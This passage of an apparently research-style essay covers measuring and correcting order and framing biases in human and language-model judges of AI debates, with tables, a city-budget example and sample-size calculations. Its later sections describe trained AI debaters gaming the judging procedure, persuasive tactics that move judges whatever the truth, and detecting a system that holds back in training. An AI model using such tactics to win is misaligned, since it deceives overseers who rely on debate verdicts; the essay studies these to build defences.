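If she gives some other reason, or still can't choose, the laboratory results don't settle whether to adopt the plan, since a country can't both adopt it and reject it. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky (1988) similarly concluded that when someone's medical decision changes with how the options are described, her choices are not enough to show what she really wants.

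She could also swap both rulings, so that Bob wins when she reads about lives saved and Alice wins when she reads about deaths. Her rulings would still contradict each other, and if she does this she has probably misread the screen. Benjamin and colleagues offered this option mainly so that students would not feel pushed towards consistency.

The laboratory should also show her pairs of rulings that already agree. If she changes many of those, her other revisions mean little. She should not know which plan the laboratory prefers, because she might then settle the contradiction by agreeing with the laboratory, as Tetlock's students agreed with their audience.

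## Order and framing corrections for language-model judges

A human judge may have to wait weeks before she can reread a debate without simply repeating her first ruling. A language model can judge it again immediately, because nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless somebody puts it in the prompt. Counterbalancing therefore requires only one extra reading of the transcript.

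Experiments with human judges usually have to show each order to different people. If a judge who saw one order votes for Alice and a judge who saw the other votes for Bob, the order may have caused the difference, or the two may disagree about immigration. Only averages over many judges can separate these explanations.

### How often order changes a model's verdict

Researchers call the order effect in model judges position bias, meaning that a judge favours whichever answer appears in a particular place in its prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 models in March and April 2026 by having each model compare pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. The bias score is the distance between one half and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first, because that answer would win half the time if position made no difference. A score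 of 0.192 means that one position won about 69 per cent of the time.

| Model | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

A model can score near zero even when order affects its verdicts. If swapping the answers changes its verdict in 20 of 100 cases, and it picks the first answer in ten of them and the second in the other ten, its score is zero. For 16 of the models, Norman and colleagues therefore also measured how often a swap changed the verdict. The median was 9 per cent on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13 to 38 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder set.

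Small models can do much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that when the order of answers was swapped in 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25 per cent of them, a small Qwen model on 44 per cent and a small Llama model on 76 per cent. According to research cited in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order bias is largest when the answers are close in quality. Debates between two copies of the same model may often be close, at least on questions of value.

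Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for giving the same verdicts when asked again, yet it was the most biased of the 21 models tested. Accuracy scores can hide the bias too. RewardBench, a common test, always lists the better answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers before using it.

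Three models built to reason at length before answering (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) were expected to score below 0.05, but only Gemini did. Their reasoning was switched off to make the comparison fair, so they might do better in normal use. The tests also used pairs of short answers, whereas a debate transcript is longer and full of contradictions.

### Averaging the two orders

Suppose a model gives Alice's answer a probability of 0.70 when her speech comes first and 0.44 when it comes second, a gap of 0.26. To combine the two probabilities, the laboratory converts each probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), averages the log-odds, and converts the average back to a probability.

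| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice first | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.847 |
| Alice second | 0.44 | 0.79 | −0.241 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.575 | 1.35 | 0.303 |

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this works. It assumes that the judge has a preference between the answers and that position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever answer it favours. Alice's log-odds are then the preference plus the shift when she goes first, and the preference minus the shift when she goes second. Adding the two cancels the shift, and subtracting one from the other cancels the preference. Here the preference is 0.303 and the shift is 0.544, so going first multiplies Alice's odds by about 1.7 and going second divides them by the same number.

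Testing a comparison in only one order cannot separate the judge's preference from its order bias. A judge that picks one answer with probability 0.70 might have a strong preference and no bias, or a weak preference and a large bias. Repeating the comparison 10,000 times in that order would only measure the 0.70 more precisely. For this reason, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) criticises leaderboards that respond to bias by collecting more data.

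The plain average of 0.70 and 0.44 is 0.57, almost the same as the result of averaging the log-odds, but the two methods can differ much more when the bias is large. Suppose a judge would give Alice odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90, if position didn't matter, and that going first multiplies her odds by 6 while going second divides them by 6. She then gets 0.98 when she goes first and 0.60 when she goes second. The plain average is 0.79, while averaging the log-odds gives the original 0.90. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this point in general terms in *DIAL*, and collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 models in both orders to study it.

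Judging each case in both orders and averaging the log-odds cancels the order effect only if the shift is the same size for both debaters within a case. The shift can differ between cases. Suppose the arguments are evenly balanced, but Bob writes much more memorable closing speeches, so speaking last multiplies Alice's odds by 1.5 and Bob's by 6. Alice's odds are then 1.5 when she speaks last and one sixth when she speaks first, and averaging the log-odds gives her a probability of 0.33. The combined verdict no longer depends on the order, but it favours Bob by two to one. A system in training could learn to write speeches that gain more from coming last than its opponent's do, and counterbalancing wouldn't stop it.

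Averaging over both orders does not remove a bias that is the same in each, such as a preference for confident language or one political side. Cai and colleagues treat the difference between models' and people's preferences as a separate problem and try to correct it with a limited number of human judgments.

#### When the model gives only a verdict

Model judges often answer "A", "B" or "tie" without a probability, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The formula then can't correct a single case, although a laboratory can still estimate the shift from many cases. For one debate, the simplest rule is to accept a verdict that is the same in both orders and record a tie otherwise. This loses some information. The judge in the example leaned slightly towards Alice overall but would have voted once for each side, so the rule would record a tie.

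The judge should also be free to declare a tie. Suppose it must choose, and it picks Alice in 60 of 100 cases. It may prefer Alice in those 60 and Bob in the other 40. Or it may prefer Alice in 30 cases and Bob in 20, and have no preference in the other 50 but pick Alice in 30 of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these possibilities.

#### Swapping only some of the cases

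A laboratory that doesn't judge every case in both orders can estimate a model's average shift from a sample of swapped cases and use it to correct the rest. Cai and colleagues tested something like this with five order-sensitive models on three sets of human preferences. When only 5 per cent of the comparisons appeared in the swapped order, a method that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting people's choices, while theirs remained stable. But if the bias is larger in close cases, a single shift for each model would correct those cases too little and easy ones too much.

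Position bias can be estimated without swapping the order of answers if there are at least three of them. Suppose a model compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the answer named first appears first each time. If each answer has a fixed score and appearing first shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, the score differences cancel, so the three log-odds add up to three times the shift. But if the judge really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is quite possible on questions of value, those preferences would look like position bias.

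Longer lists also need rotation. For models that score answers on a scale, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a procedure that lists each score equally often at each place. A five-point scale needs ten readings. The procedure also rotates the order of the criteria. If a judge assessed a debate's evidence, logic and replies in turn, as Liu and colleagues suggest, balancing the three criteria this way would take six readings.

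### Why a live debate cannot simply be reversed

Reversing the turns in Irving and colleagues' holiday debate would put Bob's reply about the expedited passport before the objection from Alice that it answers. If the model changed its verdict, it might be because the transcript no longer made sense, not because of the order of the arguments.

Running the debate again with Bob speaking first avoids the confusion but also changes the speeches. Averaging the two verdicts still balances the advantage of replying, which may be all a laboratory needs for training. But half the gap between the log-odds no longer measures the judge's bias, because part of the gap comes from the changed arguments.

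In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the debaters wrote their speeches for each round at the same time. The researchers could therefore swap the two speeches within every round. They kept the rounds in order, so no speech came before anything it answered. This turned 100 debates into 200 transcripts with matching arguments. Swapping doesn't stop a judge from giving too much weight to the last round, but both sides speak in that round. The method doesn't work if one side's job is to criticise the other's answer, because the criticism has to come after the answer.

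### Instructions and changes to a model's internal activity

Counterbalancing corrects a model's verdicts afterwards without reducing its bias. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to reduce the bias itself. They tested three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B) on four families of bias. In comparisons of two answers, order decided the choice 30 per cent of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 56 for Llama and 66 for Qwen.

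Instructions to avoid bias helped with some families and not others:

| Type of bias | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Choosing the first option in opinion questions | Position independence up 40.5% |
| Relying on social stereotypes | Accuracy up 5.9% |
| Order effects when comparing two answers | Position independence down 0.9% |
| Anchoring, sunk costs and similar errors of judgment | Accuracy down 4.4% |

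Of the tasks in the table, comparing two answers is the closest to a debate, and the instruction didn't help there. One of the study's instructions, "Think carefully and base your decision only on objective facts," resembles the instruction to be fair and unbiased in Lord and colleagues' experiments, which worked less well than considering the opposite. The human finding that telling people to be unbiased is not enough therefore seems to hold for models when they compare two answers. It doesn't hold for opinion questions, where the models had picked the first option 78 per cent of the time against an expected 37 per cent, and a warning reduced that share a lot.

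Huang and colleagues also used activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, on Llama and Qwen. They recorded the activity while a model read prompts that encouraged a bias and otherwise similar prompts that discouraged it. They then subtracted a multiple of the average difference between the two from the model's activity as it answered new questions. The bias score fell by 26 to 32 per cent.

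This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the learned direction reduced bias only 1.6 per cent more than random directions did. Steering may partly work by disturbing the model in ways that have little to do with the bias. Llama lost less than a point on average across 25 other tests, but Qwen lost 10.8 points when the researchers steered it against the family of biases that includes order effects. The prompts for that family were about vivid events being easier to recall, and didn't mention order. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, and counterbalancing currently looks like the better option.

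### Having the model restate the question

Models also show framing effects. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) summarises studies in which models' answers changed when a prompt asked what to accept instead of what to reject, or described losses instead of gains. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a 2025 study in which words such as "more" and "less" shifted models' answers towards the word used, even in comparisons with a single correct mathematical answer.

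DeFrame is a set of prompts that has the model do what the careful human judge in the flood wall example would do:

1. The model answers the question as it stands.
2. It rewrites the question in the opposite frame.
3. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for a fair and consistent answer.
4. It revises its first answer in line with the guideline.

Lim and colleagues tested DeFrame on eight small and medium-sized models with questions about social stereotypes. In one test, a short scenario mentions people from two groups and asks, for example, which of them did something wrong. The scenario doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "Unknown". On average, the models showed about twice as much bias when the question was negative as when it was positive or neutral. DeFrame reduced this gap by 92 per cent and the overall bias by 93 per cent. Other debiasing prompts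 often reduced the overall bias but left a gap between the wordings.

The researchers also added the steps one at a time. These are the sizes of the gap between wordings for one Llama model, where 0 means that the wording made no difference:

| Steps included | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Revision and guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
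| Revision, guideline and opposite frame | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that all the steps are necessary for consistent results. For this model, however, the opposite frame made a large difference only on the questions about disability. On the questions about race, simply revising the answer produced most of the improvement.

DeFrame's results may not carry over to debate judging. A prompt that makes a model more cautious will score well when the right answer is always "Unknown", but a debate judge often has to choose. Some of the paired wordings also aren't equivalent. The paper's leading example pairs "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men", and someone could believe one without the other. DeFrame shows that prompting a model to restate a question can reduce framing effects, which fits the human results on seeing both wordings, but it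 shows this only for questions about fairness.

The sequence of steps may also matter. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, students who thought carefully tended to stick to the answer they had given under the first wording. DeFrame also has the model answer before it sees the other frame. Testing a version that restates the question before the model answers would show whether models have the same problem. DeFrame makes four model calls per question, twice as many as putting the question in both wordings and combining the answers.

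### A critic for a weak judge

A judge that restates a question or considers the opposite must find what it missed on its own. In a debate, another model can point it out. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates, people improved but weaker models mostly did not. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found conditions in which weaker models do benefit, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

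In their version of debate, a strong model (the proposer) solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy, the critic, isn't assigned a side and explains whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer argues alone. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer can check.

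The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. For correct verdicts, they also checked how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the others had said.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
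|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, and the other two changes are not. The first gain falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic to quote. A weak judge may therefore treat even a strong critic's useful objection as just another opinion.

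In the three successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the system for a wrong answer. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all the gain. Judges gave the same verdict with and without later rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time. If this holds more widely, a laboratory could replace a full debate with one answer and one independent criticism. This would take less compute and leave no long exchange to reorder.

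Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the rule, and they measured the quality of verdicts without training a system on them. Their condition, that the critic is a better judge than the judge, is also hard to check on questions of value, because checking it requires an answer key. On immigration policy, the critic might be more persuasive, but nobody could show that it was more often right.

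### Agreement with stated opinions

The same study found that hearing only the proposer made judges more likely to approve its solution, whether or not it was correct. A lone consultant also often misled the mainstream human judges in Rahman and colleagues' study. Model judges therefore share the human tendency to move towards a confidently argued answer, at least on these tasks.

Other judges' opinions can have a similar effect. Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven models discuss a debate before giving their final answers. In panels of similar models, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when the models that were right had reported more confidence. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern. Combining separate votes made the human judges more accurate, but no way of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy, even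 with more of them, since voting can't correct mistakes that the models share.

Tetlock's students moved towards their audience's views when they knew them, and a model judge might do the same when its prompt reveals the evaluator's opinion. Neither of these studies tested that directly, but Huang and colleagues cite research that traces models' tendency to agree with users to training on human feedback, so it seems unwise to assume that a judge is immune. A laboratory can use counterbalancing to test for the effect, running the same debate once with a note that the evaluator favours Alice's answer and once with a note that he favours Bob's, then comparing the probabilities. If they differ, the laboratory should remove such notes from the judge's prompt, along with any published principles that hint at the wanted answer. Averaging the log-odds would cancel the effect only if the model gave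 the two notes equal weight, and it may give more weight to a note that agrees with opinions it already has from training.

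## Building the corrections into a debate

Some of these corrections undo others, so a laboratory using several has to decide their order. Suppose a city has $40 million, enough for flood defences or cooling centres (air-conditioned rooms where people can wait out a heatwave) but not both. Alice argues for the flood defences and Bob for the cooling centres. The damage each plan would prevent is partly a matter of fact, but nobody can look up how a city should weigh flooded homes against deaths from heat.

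Here is one possible sequence for a human judge, which nobody seems to have tested as a whole:

| Step | What happens | Correction | Bias it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The judge reads the question, with each plan described in two ways | Restating the question | Framing effects |
| 2 | She learns that a reviewer may ask how she reached her verdict | Predecisional accountability | Primacy |
| 3 | She reads every speech before she can vote | Holding off judgment | Early leanings that colour later evidence |
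| 4 | She reads the question again, with the descriptions in reverse order | Restating the question | Framing by the debaters |
| 5 | She writes the strongest reason against the plan she favours, then votes | Considering the opposite | Primacy and overconfidence |
| 6 | A reviewer questions some of the judges about their reasoning | Process accountability | Careless reasoning, if judges expect the questions |
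| 7 | A second panel reads the same speeches in the opposite order | Counterbalancing | Any order effect that remains |

### Before the speeches

The description of the plans might read: "Of 1,000 homes in the flood zone, the defences would protect 700 and leave 300 exposed. Of 5,000 older residents without air conditioning, the centres would have room for 4,000 and leave 1,000 without a place." Both debaters approve this text before a coin toss decides who argues for which plan. The judge needs to see both wordings from the start, because people who answer under one tend to keep their answer when they see the other.

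She should also explain the choice in her own words. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about computer science in which the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake. In their next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and other people then judged the finished transcript. The same arrangement would suit the city's debate, because a judge's questions can reveal which way she leans, and the debaters could tailor their arguments to that.

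The instructions then tell her what to expect:

> A reviewer may ask how you reached your verdict. The questions will be the same whichever plan you choose. Some of what the debaters say may be irrelevant. You are choosing only between these two plans.

The first sentence has to come before the speeches to have any effect on primacy. It is also the most likely to do harm, because people who are held accountable can give more weight to irrelevant details and decoys. The other two sentences are simple attempts to prevent that.

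*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tells model judges to ignore persuasive language and to count a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the debater may have invented the result. For the city, the equivalent would be a fact sheet that both debaters help write and an instruction to disregard any figure that isn't on it. This gives the judge something to check, and Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped model judges only when the judges checked the critic's claims. She must still decide how much a flooded home matters, but the fact sheet prevents invented flood statistics from deciding the verdict.

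### Recording her leaning

A laboratory can't tell whether a debate changed judges' views unless it knows what they thought beforehand. Irving and Askell include a sample form that asks judges how confident they are before they read the debate.

But asking for a leaning can change the final verdict, as it did in the Polish study of criminal cases. The judge in this procedure is also accountable, so she may defend any leaning she has stated, as Tetlock's students did.

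The laboratory can avoid most of this by choosing, say, one judge in five at random to give a probability before the debate and after every round. It promises these judges that nobody will ask them to defend their ratings, and it doesn't use their verdicts for training. The other judges give no rating until they vote. The laboratory can then compare the two groups' final verdicts to see whether giving ratings changed them, but it needs many judges to be sure. With 100 judges in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points.

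Software can make the other judges wait to vote. Liu and colleagues had participants read the turns in sequence, with a minimum time for each. The voting form opened only after participants had marked every turn as read, though they could still form an opinion before then.

### Writing a reason and voting

After the last speech, the judge rereads both descriptions of each plan, because the debaters will have spent several rounds on whichever description suits them. Before voting, she writes down why the plan she favours could be wrong.

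Writing a reason can make decoys and middle positions more attractive to a judge who expects a reviewer to read it, so the form should ask her only what makes the other plan better. A judge who favours the flood defences might write, "Floods come once in a generation, but heat kills people here every summer." She writes one reason, or a few if they come easily.

One result seems to support the checklist that Liu and colleagues suggest. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who focused on things like motive. But participants wrote these explanations after voting, and physical evidence may have been clearer in the easier stories. The city's debate also has no comparable evidence on the question of what matters most. A long checklist might help a debater who pads its case,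 because it gives the judge more places to record weak points.

The judge also gives a probability with her vote. The Alignment Project of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether training could give more weight to confident judges. There is some evidence that confidence is informative. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time overall, and 74 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. However, when the researchers combined judges' votes, accuracy rose by about 19 points after the debate whether or not they weighted the votes by confidence.

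Weighting votes by confidence also conflicts with considering the opposite, which is supposed to make overconfident people less sure. A judge who does this carefully would count for less than one who does it carelessly. On a question of value, high confidence may reflect only strong political opinions. It seems better to count the votes equally and use the probabilities only for measurement.

### Who reviews the verdict

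The laboratory randomly picks which judges to question, and the reviewer asks them which of the losing side's points was strongest and why it wasn't enough. If the mayor is known to want cooling centres, someone from the mayor's office is a bad choice of reviewer.

The judge's vote should be final before the review begins. If she could change it afterward, she might adopt the reviewer's opinion, which she may be able to guess from his tone. Because the vote is final, the review can't improve that verdict, and it helps only because she knew beforehand that it might happen.

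To improve, judges also need practice on debates with known answers. Irving and Askell suggest peer review and training in argument as well. They hope to find or train "superjudges", like the amateur forecasters who consistently beat professionals in Tetlock's research. They ask whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. Nobody has yet shown that it carries over from detective stories or science to a city's budget.

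### The second panel

The second panel can read the same speeches in the opposite order only if both debaters write each round at the same time, as Carro and colleagues' debaters did. The order of the plans on the ballot and the order of the two descriptions can also influence the verdict. Balancing all three in every combination takes eight judges, but four are enough to give each arrangement equal weight:

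| Judge | Speaks first in each round | First on the ballot | Description that comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, judge 1 | Alice | Flood defences | Protected |
| Panel 1, judge 2 | Alice | Cooling centres | Left exposed |
| Panel 2, judge 1 | Bob | Flood defences | Left exposed |
| Panel 2, judge 2 | Bob | Cooling centres | Protected |

Alice speaks first for two of the four judges, the flood defences come first on the ballot for two, and the third arrangement is also split evenly. No two of these arrangements always occur together. Larger panels can repeat the pattern.

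Adding judges who all read the debate in the same order would make the order effect worse. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, under which majority voting turns slightly good judgments into very good ones and slightly bad judgments into worse ones. Majority voting also amplifies a bias. Suppose each judge has a 60 per cent chance of voting for Alice's plan when she speaks first and a 40 per cent chance when she speaks second. If five judges vote independently, their majority supports her 68 per cent of the time when they all read Alice first and 32 per cent when they all read Bob first, so the gap grows from 20 points with one judge to about 36 with five.

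If the two panels disagree, the laboratory could decline to give a verdict. Irving and Askell call giving up "our most powerful intervention", meaning that people can recognise questions they can't answer and stop AI systems from pretending to answer them. Declining makes sense when the city wants advice, but in training it creates a bad incentive if a tie earns each debater half a win. A debater with a 30 per cent chance of winning would do better by making the verdict depend on the order of the speeches, so that the panels disagree. Rewarding each debater according to the average of both panels' probabilities, taken in log-odds, avoids this, because disagreement then earns nothing in itself.

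### Debaters that train against the procedure

Training rewards debaters for any tactic that wins, including those the procedure fails to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's debate speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early anchor, while keeping the facts of the story the same. This moved judges towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. Only 30 per cent of judges could tell afterwards which side had used these tactics. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. The researchers instructed the models to use the tactics, so the experiment doesn't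 show how often training would produce them.

The procedure for the city has gaps that are easy to find:

- Alice could save a striking claim for the last round, when Bob can't answer it. Liu and colleagues' debate rules dealt with this by banning new evidence from the rebuttals.
- Alice could mention a feeble objection to her own plan, such as that flood walls are ugly, so that a judge who needs a reason against it copies that one. The form could require a reason from Bob's speeches instead.
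- Alice could offer a sentence that is easy to repeat to a reviewer, for instance that nobody ever regretted being ready for a flood. The reviewer can ask what it has to do with cooling centres.
- Alice could appeal to safety, fairness, heritage and jobs in turn, until one of them suits the judge. The debate rules could make each side name the main value behind its plan in the first round.

AI debaters may be especially prone to the last tactic. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 judges from university debate teams compared human and AI-generated debates without knowing which were which. The AI debates expressed values clearly, with GPT-5.4 scoring 6.01 out of 7. But when asked which of two debates stuck more closely to a central value, judges chose the human one 74 per cent of the time.

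Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. One requirement is that the judges' systematic errors stay within some limit, though they don't know how small the errors must be. They suggest measuring the errors in trial debates and, where nobody knows the right answer, at least checking whether the judges show known biases. They also suggest choosing the number and type of judges carefully, and letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Debaters would object to each other's best arguments as well as the unfair ones, so somebody else would have to rule on the objections.

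Their argument covers only questions about AI research and excludes value judgments, partly because they expect people to be less biased about research. The most detailed case for debate therefore doesn't cover the city's question, so trial debates matter more for it.

To detect a system that holds back in training, Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further while Alice stays the same. This could also expose gaps in the judging procedure. The forum post *Can we trust the judge?* proposes building cognitive biases into this kind of training. The laboratory could train Bob against the city's judging procedure for a while, then measure the judges' order effect again on his new speeches. If the effect has grown, he has probably found a way around the corrections. The laboratory would need to repeat this check, because a correction that works on untrained debaters may fail as they train.

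### An order-gap test without an answer key

Irving and Askell explain how to test for bias when the right answer is only partly known. In one experiment, researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs and varied whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Nobody knew which applicants the employers should have called, but most people would agree that the name should not have mattered.

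The order of the speeches should not matter either. The laboratory measures the order gap, which is the share of judges who vote for a plan when its debater speaks first minus the share when that debater speaks second. It does this with and without a correction. These hypothetical figures show the percentage who vote for Alice's plan:

| | Alice first | Bob first | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 60 | 40 | 20 points |
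| Debate with the correction | 55 | 45 | 10 points |

Each judge votes once, in one of the four cells. The number of verdicts needed to detect a fall from 20 points to 10 comes from the following calculation, where n is the number of verdicts in each cell:

1. A single vote with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The share of n votes therefore has a variance of at most 0.25/n.
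2. The difference between the two gaps combines four such shares, so its variance is at most 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n, and its standard error is 1/√n.
3. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.
4. The difference here is 0.10, so 0.10 = 2.80/√n. This gives √n = 28 and n = 784.

Four cells of 784 verdicts make 3,136 in total. Using the exact percentages in the table instead of the maximum variance lowers the number per cell only to about 764. By the same method, detecting a 20-point order gap in plain debates takes about 200 verdicts in total, so detecting a correction that halves the gap takes about 16 times as many as detecting the gap itself. Detecting a correction that removes the whole gap would take about 780 verdicts, and one that removes a quarter of it would take about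 12,500.

Existing experiments are much smaller. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges. Dividing those judges equally among these four cells would have given a standard error of about 10 points and roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting the fall. Carro and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed at least 20 people in each of ten groups to detect a medium-sized effect of a different kind, and they recruited 507 in all. With 20 verdicts per cell, the standard error of this test would be about 22 points, twice the size of the fall.

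The larger experiment would still be affordable. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and at that rate 3,136 verdicts would cost about $14,000 plus fees. Recruitment would be easier if each person judged several debates, but the laboratory would need more verdicts in total if some people are more sensitive to order than others.

A test for order effects should spread its verdicts over many questions. With 40 debates, each would get about 20 verdicts per cell, too few to measure one debate's gap accurately, but the spread of the 40 gaps would still be useful. Chance alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of about 16 points. If they vary much more than that, some debates may show primacy and others recency, and the two could cancel out to give an average gap near zero.

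The order gap would also shrink if a correction pushed nearly all the judges towards cooling centres, whichever side spoke first. The laboratory should therefore check whether the overall split of votes changed, and run the same correction on debates with known answers to see whether accuracy falls.

Even then, the result would show only that one way of judging is less sensitive to order than another. Irving and Askell think such comparisons may carry over to more advanced AI systems better than a claim that debate finds the truth some fixed share of the time.

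Conflicts between corrections are harder to measure. Suppose accountability cuts the order gap by 10 points among judges who write a reason against their preferred plan, but not at all among judges who don't. Detecting that difference takes about 12,500 verdicts, four times as many as testing one correction alone. A laboratory with money for about 3,100 verdicts should probably test the whole procedure against a plain debate, and remove steps only if it works.
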